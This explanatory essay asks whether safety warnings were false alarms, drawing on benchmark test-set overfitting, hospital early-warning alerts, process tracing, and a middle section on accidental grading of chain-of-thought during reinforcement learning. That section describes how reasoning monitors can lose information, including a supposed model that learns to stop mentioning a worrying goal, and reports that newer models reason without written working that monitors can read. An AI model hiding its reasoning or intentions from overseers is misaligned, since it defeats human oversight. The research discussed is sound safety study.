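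The two gaps are impossible to separate for a single model, but they should affect a series of models differently. Later models followed more years of tuning on the old test set, so overfitting should make their accuracy drop more on the new one, but it dropped less. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was close to 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. A model that scored 90 per cent on the old test set scored about 79 per cent on the new one, and a model that scored 95 per cent scored about 88. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one.

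Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They showed how easily this could happen by assembling three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed only in how many paid labellers had agreed that an image belonged to its category. Average accuracy fell by about 12 points on the set that most closely matched the original in labeller agreement, but rose by 2 points on the set with the highest agreement.

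The results don't exclude every form of overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the later models would still have kept their lead. Recht and colleagues pointed out that excluding this possibility would require a second test set drawn at random from the same collection as the first.

### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, has such test sets. Its organisers divide the test examples into two parts. Entrants can submit many models during a competition, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on the first part. When the competition closes, the organisers use the second part to decide the final ranking.

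*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final results of more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The competitions covered many subjects and kinds of model, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to image recognition.

But Kaggle's competitions did have some precautions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) notes that Kaggle limited how often entrants could resubmit and, to some extent, how precisely it reported their scores. Both limits make it harder to exploit the public leaderboard. Entrants also knew that a hidden test would decide who won, which gave them a reason for restraint that a researcher with only one test set lacks. These precautions may therefore have averted some overfitting.

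Lubos Motl's team did not take this precaution in a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, which attracted almost 2,000 participants. The team was first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to overfitting, since the team had said it adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, shows others in which public and final scores differed considerably, although this can also happen because the two scores are calculated on dissimilar sets of examples.

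Small test sets are more vulnerable to overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a competition for solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Even the milder of the two worst-case formulas gives an error of about 30 points here, compared with less than 2 points for the same number of scores on ImageNet's 50,000 images. Good results on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that the ARC Prize organisers can ignore the warning.

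### Why the predicted overfitting did not appear

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the accuracy of heavily used benchmarks, and not all of these explanations support the same conclusion about whether the warning was a false alarm.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models two at a time, and counted a pair as agreeing on an image if both were right or both wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. When models are so alike, the best score among them depends less on luck. In the example with 30 versions of a model, the best would score 90 per cent instead of 92 if all 30 made exactly the same mistakes.

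Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could grade on ImageNet before one of the scores was likely to be wrong by more than a percentage point. For models chosen in advance, the standard calculation gives about 257,000. Accounting for the similarity between models gives about four times as many.

Feldman and colleagues pointed to the number of categories. Learning that a model's answer is wrong reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but reveals very little when there are 1,000 possible answers. They proved that, within limits, the number of scores needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. When they tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose, using a good model to narrow down the likely answers, their best method inflated the score by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 submissions. Researchers who were simply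 trying to build better models would be unlikely to inflate it that much by accident.

Blum and Hardt's explanation concerns how researchers use the scores. They designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. If the entrant's best error rate is 20 per cent and the margin is half a point, a model with an error rate of 19.8 per cent leaves the displayed score at 20 per cent, and the entrant learns nothing else about it. If the model's error rate is 19.2 per cent, the leaderboard rounds it to the nearest half point and shows 19 per cent. Small differences are often due to luck, and hiding them prevents entrants from building on it. In the worst case, the error in the Ladder's scores grows only very slowly with the number of submissions.

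Most benchmarks have no such rule, but researchers may follow something like it out of habit, since they tend to adopt a new method only if it clearly beats the previous best. If this habit protected ImageNet from overfitting, then overfitting was an averted side effect, because chasing every small gain would have inflated the scores. The warning would deserve little of the credit, though, because researchers had the habit for other reasons.

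The other two explanations suggest a false alarm. Nobody made models similar or gave ImageNet 1,000 categories to protect its test set, and under these explanations the scores would have stayed accurate without any precaution. That conclusion would apply only to benchmarks with many categories and similar models, not to a yes-or-no test that researchers attempted with very different methods.

Recht and colleagues said their experiments offered little evidence for choosing between the Ladder-like habit and a limited range of models as explanations. Mania and colleagues expected the full explanation to combine several of the proposals. Scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 remained a good guide to progress, but how much researchers' habits contributed to this is still unknown.

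### An experiment without the habit

Fregonara and colleagues took the habit out of the process. In October 2026 they reported what happens when a computer always picks the model with the highest test score, however small its lead. They repeated the following steps 30 times for each type of model:

1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
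3. Measure the accuracy of all 30 models on the validation set and on the test set.
4. Pick the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy, and compare the two on the test set.

They defined the inflation as

gap = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test).

Here, A is accuracy, D_test is the test set, λ_test is the hyperparameter setting with the highest test accuracy, and λ_val is the one with the highest validation accuracy. If the model chosen on the validation set gets 93.6 per cent of the test examples right and the model chosen on the test set gets 93.7 per cent, the gap is 0.1 percentage points. The gap can't be negative, because λ_test by definition has the highest test accuracy of all 30 settings.

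This design removes selection bias because both choices come from the same 30 trained models. A comparison of published models would mix the effect of tuning on the test set with every other difference between researchers who do it and those who don't.

The experiment covered eight types of model on each of five benchmarks, for a total of 36,000 trained models. Two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, used images or similar signals. MNIST-1D is a simplified version of a task in which models recognise handwritten digits. The other three, MRPC, RTE and CoLA, were language tasks. In MRPC, a model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

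As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on the test data. Those models scored between 98.9 and 100 per cent, so they had ample capacity to overfit.

Choosing hyperparameters on the test set produced a statistically significant advantage for all 40 pairs of model and benchmark. Trying only about three combinations of hyperparameters was enough on MNIST-1D and MRPC, and about 13 on CIFAR-10. But the advantage was small. The next table compares it with run-to-run variation, the standard deviation of a model's test accuracy when the researchers repeated the whole process with a different data split and new random numbers.

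| Benchmark | Average gap, by type of model | Run-to-run variation | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.76 to 2.54 points | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.21 to 0.29 points | 48% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.21 to 1.41 points | 13% |

The average gap was smaller than the run-to-run variation for 20 of these 24 combinations. The four exceptions were all on MRPC, where the gap was at most 1.13 times the variation. Results on RTE and CoLA were similar to those on MRPC.

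The gap was often zero because the same model came first on both sets. One combination of hyperparameters tends to be better than the others whichever examples researchers use to compare them, so looking at the test set gains them nothing. Zero gaps were less common in the language tasks, which have fewer examples, so luck has more effect on which model comes first. When the researchers tried 100 combinations instead of 30 for one MNIST-1D model, with larger datasets, the share of runs with a zero gap fell only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent.

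They also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models chosen on the test set did no better on those images than the models chosen on the validation set, apart from random variation, so their advantage on the original test examples came from inflated scores.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. It was the same under both selection rules on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent models swapped places in each ranking, and the pair on MRPC differed by only 0.3 points to begin with. The best model on each dataset was the same under both rules, because choosing on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts.

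The rankings hold only if every developer follows the same rule. On MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.2 per cent and RoBERTa 86.0 when the researchers chose both models on the validation set, but RoBERTa scored 87.1 when they chose it on the test set. If only RoBERTa's developers had used the test set this way, RoBERTa would have taken first place from a slightly better model. A developer who skips the precaution can thus harm those who take it, even if the average inflation is small.

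Run-to-run variation is not an entirely reassuring yardstick for inflation from tuning on the test set, which always raises the score. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, which raises some scores and lowers others, but it does not remove this inflation.

The experiment also tested a mild version of the practice, because in a random search, earlier scores do not influence which hyperparameters the computer tries next. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that people and more advanced search programs learn from earlier scores and could overfit more. Each gap also came from a single search, whereas thousands of researchers reuse a popular benchmark over many years. The work with new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 covered that longer history but could not isolate its effect. The case against serious overfitting therefore rests on one realistic study and a separate, well-controlled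 one.

### Whether a small side effect makes a false alarm

In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on the test set inflated scores for every type of model. The warning was right in that sense, but the effect was smaller than many researchers feared.

People who repeat the warning usually also mean that inflated scores will mislead researchers about which model is better. On these five benchmarks, that was a false alarm as long as everyone tuned in the same way, but the warning was justified when only some did and the models' scores were close.

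The worst-case formulas describe what someone could achieve by using every score as efficiently as possible to learn the answers. They are not forecasts of ordinary practice, so researchers who were not trying to learn the answers could not refute them by achieving less.

To count such cases, an investigator has to decide how large a side effect must be to matter. A threshold of half a point of inflation would confirm the warning for 16 of the 24 combinations in the table, all of them on MNIST-1D and MRPC. A threshold of one point would confirm it for 12, and two points for none, so the choice of threshold alone can change the verdict on the warning from mostly right to entirely wrong. Investigators can avoid choosing the answer they prefer by setting the threshold before they look at the results and basing it on a decision the scores will inform. For example, an inflation of 0.18 points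 is serious if researchers adopt a new method for an improvement of 0.2 points, but not if they look only for improvements of 5 points.

### Accidental grading of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. People or other models can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can identify such things as whether a model's actions will cause harm.

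The *grader* that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning is often another language model. If the grader also sees the model's reasoning, training may favour reasoning that scores well over reasoning that accurately reflects what the model is doing. Researchers therefore predicted that grading the reasoning would make it less informative. The precaution is to hide the reasoning from the grader.

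*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, warned more generally that monitorability might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite several earlier experiments in which training against a monitor lowered monitorability.

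In 2026 OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of training automatically and used it to check its earlier training runs. The company found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mistake affected 1.5 per cent of the *trajectories*, the records of a model's reasoning and actions on a task. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

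Before publishing its post, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but described what the evidence could not rule out. OpenAI added information to the post in response.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward calculation in the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes in the training of Opus 4.6.

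The companies skipped the precaution by accident, not because they thought their models were unusually safe, so these cases are more informative than deliberate decisions to ignore the warning would have been. But the accidents only partly removed the precaution. OpenAI's graders did not see the reasoning in 98.5 per cent of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the outcome is at best evidence of what happens when graders see the reasoning in a small share of trajectories.

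### What OpenAI measured

One of OpenAI's two main kinds of evidence was a comparison of scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. It found no easily measurable difference. If the reasoning does not affect the scores, training does not reward changes to it.

Second, OpenAI tracked a monitorability score from its earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score is the share of misbehaving outputs that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other outputs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. OpenAI found that the score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training.

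OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the mistake had not affected the score. This is the strongest evidence of the three. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. A steady score during that model's training is weaker evidence, because a loss from the grading could have cancelled out a gain from something else.

Redwood's reviewer called the evidence "moderately strong". It removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have caused.

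### Objections about the dose and the score

Part of the remaining concern was that even a very small change in the scores could matter with enough training. OpenAI's comparison of graders shows that seeing the reasoning did not change the scores very much. Graders that saw it agreed with those that did not about as often as two graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. Redwood pointed out that graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 per cent of the time, in which case the comparison would miss an effect on 1 per cent of the scores.

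Redwood then estimated how much training such an effect could involve. If the whole of the reinforcement learning used ten trillion tokens, graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of it, and seeing it changed 1 per cent of those scores, then the affected scores covered

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

The figure of ten trillion is Redwood's guess, because OpenAI treats the amount as commercially sensitive. But Redwood thought it plausible that even 1.5 per cent of the model's training exceeded the total training in almost all of the research on how quickly monitorability declines. A small share of the model's training can therefore still be large compared with the experiments behind the warning.

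OpenAI had partly anticipated this objection. It ran further experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties it measured in the reasoning did not change substantially. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties but noted that others might change faster.

Redwood's other main objection was that useful information could disappear without changing the score. The score depends on how well a monitor recognises misbehaviour in a set of tests, so it would not reflect the loss of something that a model wrote very rarely. Redwood gave the example of a model that mentions a worrying goal in one of every 1,000 affected trajectories and learns to stop doing so. This would change only about 15 in every million of the model's trajectories and leave the score unchanged, but researchers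 would lose evidence that something was wrong with the model.

OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer put the chance that the mistake had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3 per cent, and expected monitors to remain about as good at catching harmful actions even if it had. This estimate is a personal judgement that depends partly on trust in OpenAI. The reviewer considered the published evidence reasonable if one assumes that OpenAI had good grounds for the claims it did not explain, but thought it would not convince a reader who suspects selective reporting.

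Whether the warning was a false alarm again depends on what was predicted. If the prediction was that any grading of the reasoning would greatly lower the monitorability score, it was a false alarm for GPT-5.4 Instant, where the re-run supplies both Y(0) and Y(1), and probably for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The evidence does not settle whether grading would remove rare but important statements. It also does not settle what would happen if a developer let graders see all of the reasoning throughout training, because OpenAI did nothing like this.

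### A later decline with other causes

Monitorability could still fall in later models, and people might then conclude that the warning about grading had been right. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models it had tested before release. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

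One change is that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

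A model could gain this ability even if no one graded its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in model design improve the ability. The study also linked ordinary reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to another sign of lower monitorability. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that direct pressure on the reasoning did not cause Astra's lower monitorability. Flawed rewards for a model's answers are another possible cause, since they were enough to make its reasoning less informative in Yan and Hewitt's experiments.

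A decline alone would therefore not confirm the warning. To confirm it, someone would have to compare models that differed only in whether graders had seen their reasoning. A new model whose graders never saw its reasoning may still be a poor comparison, because OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. If the accident changed how GPT-5.4 Thinking writes its reasoning, a model trained on its outputs could inherit the change.

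## Evidence from hospital alarms that change the outcome they predict

Many hospitals use software that checks patients' records and alerts staff when someone is likely to deteriorate. These systems issue far more warnings than machine learning researchers do. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports 226,316 alerts at six American hospitals in less than two years. Hospitals also record what happens to each patient, so researchers can measure how often a successful response makes an alarm look false.

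*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. A standard evaluation counts the prediction as an error because the predicted outcome did not occur. False positives can therefore include patients who stayed well because staff responded. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2, the standard early warning score in English hospitals, produces many false positives, but the number of false positives alone does not show how many of the alarms were mistaken.

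### A worked example with 100 patients

Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff treated no one, the alarm's *precision*, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, would be 40 per cent. Instead, staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. Only 10 patients deteriorate, so the apparent precision is 10 per cent. The hospital's records show 90 apparent false alarms, although only 60 of those alarms were false.

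The same records would result if only 10 patients had been in danger and the treatment did nothing. To tell which is true, the hospital could choose 20 of the 100 at random and leave them untreated. About 8 of them would deteriorate if the treatment works, compared with about 2 if it does nothing. Treatment would have prevented about 6 of those 8 deteriorations. With so few patients, chance could easily produce any number from 4 to 12, so the hospital would need a larger group to measure the precision well.

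Few hospitals would withhold treatment from patients they believed to be in danger. Withholding the alarm and letting staff care for the patients as usual is easier to justify, but it measures the effect of the alarm rather than that of the treatment. If staff would have noticed and saved 3 of the 20 patients without an alarm, only 5 would deteriorate. The comparison would then show that the alarm prevents 3 deteriorations, although the treatment prevents 6. The effect of a warning about model training can likewise differ from the effect of the precaution it prompts.

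### The early warning paradox

In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) showed how successful treatment can make a useful warning sign look worthless. They used records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well age and the level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat. Yet haemoglobin predicted death no better than chance, while age, which nobody can treat, predicted it far better. A hospital that relied on this result might send a doctor to the oldest patient on the ward instead of to one who was bleeding.

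Logan Ellis and colleagues attribute the result to successful treatment of patients with low haemoglobin. The experiment fits that explanation but does not prove it, because it had no untreated group for comparison. Haemoglobin might also predict death poorly if, for example, many patients had lived with mild anaemia for years.

The paradox also affects comparisons between old and new alarms. Researchers often report that machine learning models predict deterioration in past records better than a hospital's existing warning system. But staff were responding to the existing system, so the patients it helped save appear in the records as people who were never in danger. A model trained on those records may become good at finding patients who will deteriorate whatever staff do, but poor at finding those whom staff could save. Logan Ellis and colleagues point out that if an ideal system flagged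 only patients who could be saved, and always in time, its alarms would be associated with fewer deaths.

Adding treatments to the data doesn't easily solve the problem. Doctors give blood transfusions to patients who are already in danger, so a simple analysis could make transfusions look harmful.

### Models as victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) explained in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that, in general, the more a model and the treatments that follow it improve outcomes, the faster the model appears to get worse. Hospitals can respond to a decline in accuracy by refitting the model to recent patients, but Lenert and colleagues warned that this may not be the best remedy.

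*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) explains why refitting can fail. Suppose a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital, and a model's risk scores reflect this. Doctors use the scores to take high-risk patients off the drug, and fewer of them are admitted. Analysts then fit a new model to the original prescriptions and the later admissions. People listed as taking the drug now have few admissions, so the new model underestimates its danger. If the new model replaces the old one, doctors lose their reason to take patients off the drug.

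The first model estimates the risk for a patient with given characteristics. The second estimates the risk for such a patient after doctors have responded to the first model, so its estimate is no longer valid once the hospital withdraws the first model.

Refitting a model repeatedly can make its scores alternate. Suppose a type of patient has a risk of 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above 30 per cent. The first model gives these patients a score of 50 per cent, so doctors treat them. The second model, fitted to the treated patients, gives them a score of 10 per cent, so doctors stop treating them, and the third model gives 50 per cent again. Liley and colleagues proved that scores can keep alternating between two values if doctors' responses change the risk strongly enough, and that they settle if the effect is weak enough.

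A stable score can also mislead doctors. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same two risks, in which doctors adjust the strength of treatment to the score. The score could settle at 30 per cent, because that score prompts a moderate treatment that lowers the actual risk to 30 per cent. The score would be accurate, but patients would receive weaker treatment than their untreated risk of 50 per cent justified.

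A model can also look accurate because it caused harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives some transplant patients with lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. Doctors reserve an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so the transplant patients don't get it and die. A model refitted to those deaths then predicts a survival rate of zero for such patients.

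Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used the records of 130,000 patients to simulate how quickly refitting could damage a model. In one experiment, the model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. For some patients whom the model had correctly flagged, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if treatment had saved them. They then refitted the model and set it to catch 90 per cent of deaths. If treatment saved 5 per cent of the correctly flagged patients, one refit reduced the share of survivors whom the model left unflagged from 44 to 27 per cent. But the simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients with low scores and that 1 per cent of those correctly classed as safe died as a result, so successful treatment may not account for the whole decline.

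A model that succeeds can also distort the data used to train another. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a new model to predict death after doctors had used an earlier one to predict kidney injury. Kidney injury had preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data. When the earlier model helped doctors prevent half of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data. The share of survivors that the new model correctly left unflagged fell from 63 to 54 per cent.

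Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients whose predictions staff had acted on, and also tried removing those patients from the data. Neither correction fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record which predictions led to action. According to I.M. Matters (2023), an editorial published with the study compared the decline to the collapse of language models trained on their own output. The hospital data, however, describe real patients, and they degrade the new model because they don't show what would have happened without the old one.

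### Estimating the risk without treatment

In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied to Lenert and colleagues that a model used to guide treatment should predict a counterfactual, the patient's risk if nobody intervenes. Otherwise it will give low risk scores to high-risk patients because doctors successfully treated similar people in the past.

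The simplest way to estimate untreated risk is to leave treated patients out of the data. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) found in simulations that this method gave correct results only when patients had received treatment at random. Doctors usually treat the people at highest risk, so the remaining patients are healthier than the group as a whole.

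A better method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. Analysts estimate each patient's probability of receiving treatment, p, and count each untreated patient 1/(1 − p) times. If doctors treat four out of five patients of a certain type, each untreated patient of that type counts as five. The method fails if doctors treat everyone above a certain risk, because that group then has no untreated patients to count. It also fails if doctors base their decisions on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looks.

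### Holdout sets and their size

Liley and colleagues proposed a *holdout set*, a group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate a score. Their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care, and analysts can fit the next model to these outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate, but more patients go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

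cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Here N is the total number of patients and n is the number in the holdout set. The average cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score from a model trained on n patients. The cost might be measured as the number of people who develop a disease. The first few thousand patients in the holdout set improve the model a lot, but later ones improve it less. The holdout set is the best size when adding another patient would raise that patient's expected cost by as much as it lowers the total cost for everyone else.

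They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, N is about 400,000. Using partly simulated data, they estimated the best holdout size as 10,271 by one method and 13,313 by another, or roughly 3 per cent of pregnancies. The two sizes gave almost the same expected number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size mattered little. Making the holdout set too large is generally safer than making it too small, because a poorly trained model affects everyone who receives a score.

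The best share of patients to hold out is smaller in larger populations. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients it learns from, quadrupling the population only doubles the best size for the holdout set.

People in the holdout set still receive the best care available without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this can be more ethical than having no holdout set, which would leave the whole population with inaccurate scores. They accept that a holdout set is unsuitable where nobody can safely go without a score. The comparison becomes less reliable if doctors learn which patients the model usually flags and apply that knowledge to patients in the holdout set. Hospitals can reduce this problem by assigning different doctors to the two groups.

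### Randomised trials of alerts

A randomised trial uses the same kind of comparison to test whether an alarm helps patients. Wilson and colleagues ran one with 6,030 patients who had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that staff often overlook. For about half of them, chosen at random, a message appeared when a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. For the others, the computer logged a silent alert that staff could not see. The researchers counted how many patients in each group died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury within 14 days.

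| | With alerts | With silent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded the kidney injury | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Staff ordered a fluid drip within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Patient died, needed dialysis or got worse | 21.3% | 20.9% |

Staff responded to the alerts, but their patients did no better than those in the silent group, where about as many avoided all three outcomes. If the hospitals had shown alerts for everyone, about 79 per cent of patients would have avoided those outcomes after a warning, and someone could have credited the alerts because there was no silent group for comparison. When staff respond to a warning and the outcome does not occur, that therefore does not prove they prevented it. The trial does not show that kidney treatment is useless, because patients in both groups received it and the alerts changed their care only slightly.

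The alerts may even have done harm. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6 per cent of those without. Wilson and colleagues thought chance was unlikely to explain the difference, but they chose this grouping only after seeing the results. They could not identify a cause. Extra fluids did not seem to explain the higher death rate, but the alerts may have distracted staff from more important work or prompted unnecessary treatment.

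In two other trials, alerts also changed care without improving outcomes. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), cited by Logan Ellis and colleagues, alerts led doctors to stop more drugs that can damage the kidneys. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments for 2,208 patients. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a review of 13 studies, found no link between alerts and lower mortality, but did find that kidney injury was less likely to get worse with alerts.

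Alerts for sepsis have shown more benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which an alert, combined with a message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Only 3 of the 11 studies reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* examined the alarm's effects on care or patients, not just its accuracy.

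### What carries over to model training

Developers can use re-runs as a holdout set. A team that regularly fine-tunes small models could leave a data filter out of a few randomly chosen runs to keep checking whether the filter is still needed as the training recipe changes. This holdout set raises a smaller ethical problem than one in a hospital, because a model that the team tests and never releases need not harm anyone.

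The number of cases needed is a greater obstacle. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,512 patients in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 24.5 to 19.6 per cent. Only about 40 runs in each group would give the same chance of detecting that a precaution had reduced a side effect from 40 to 10 per cent of runs. That many runs may be affordable for small models, but not for the largest ones.

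Companies also don't adopt precautions at random, so comparing companies brings the same selection bias as comparing patients whom doctors chose to treat with those they did not. Weighting can correct for this only if researchers know what influenced each company's decision whether to filter its data, and only if some companies with similar data did not filter.

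## Evidence from records and from what people say afterwards

Evidence about T(0), whether the developer would have taken the precaution without the warning, has to come from documents written at the time and from what people say later. Re-runs and holdout sets provide none, because nobody can repeat a company's decision with the warning removed.

### Process tracing

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they ask why a government made a particular decision. One of their methods, *process tracing*, uses evidence from within a single case, often the order of events, to decide between rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies.

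- A *straw-in-the-wind test* makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. Straker's pocket contained a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about. This hints at a financial motive for fixing the race, but it proves little.
- A *hoop test* is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive. One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon, so Holmes could not rule him out, but carrying it did not make him guilty.
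- A *smoking-gun test* nearly proves a hypothesis that passes it, although a hypothesis that fails may still be true. A maid carried the drugged food from Straker's house to the stable boy, so the plan to drug him must have begun in that household.
- A *doubly decisive test* confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, but several tests together sometimes can.

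The next table applies the tests to the claim that a developer deleted leaked test questions because of a published warning. The figures are invented and assume an investigator who initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.

| Test and evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability of the claim if not found |
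|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: the technical report cites the warning | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop: the filter is newer than the warning | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun: a note attached to the code change gives the warning as the reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive: a complete log of the decision gives the warning as the only reason | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

The note on the code change is strong evidence because few engineers would write it if it were untrue. Its absence means little, because most engineers don't explain their changes in such detail. A filter older than the warning almost refutes the claim, but a newer one only weakly supports it, because engineers could have added it for many other reasons.

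Collier points out that passing several straw-in-the-wind tests can add up to important evidence. With the figures in the table, passing four independent tests of this kind would raise the probability from 50 to 84 per cent. Four documents that repeat the same press release would count as one test.

The kind of test a piece of evidence provides also depends on what the investigator already knows. The date of the filter is a hoop test only if the developer could not have heard the warning before its publication. If the researchers had circulated a draft or given talks about it, a filter added before publication would only cast some doubt on the claim.

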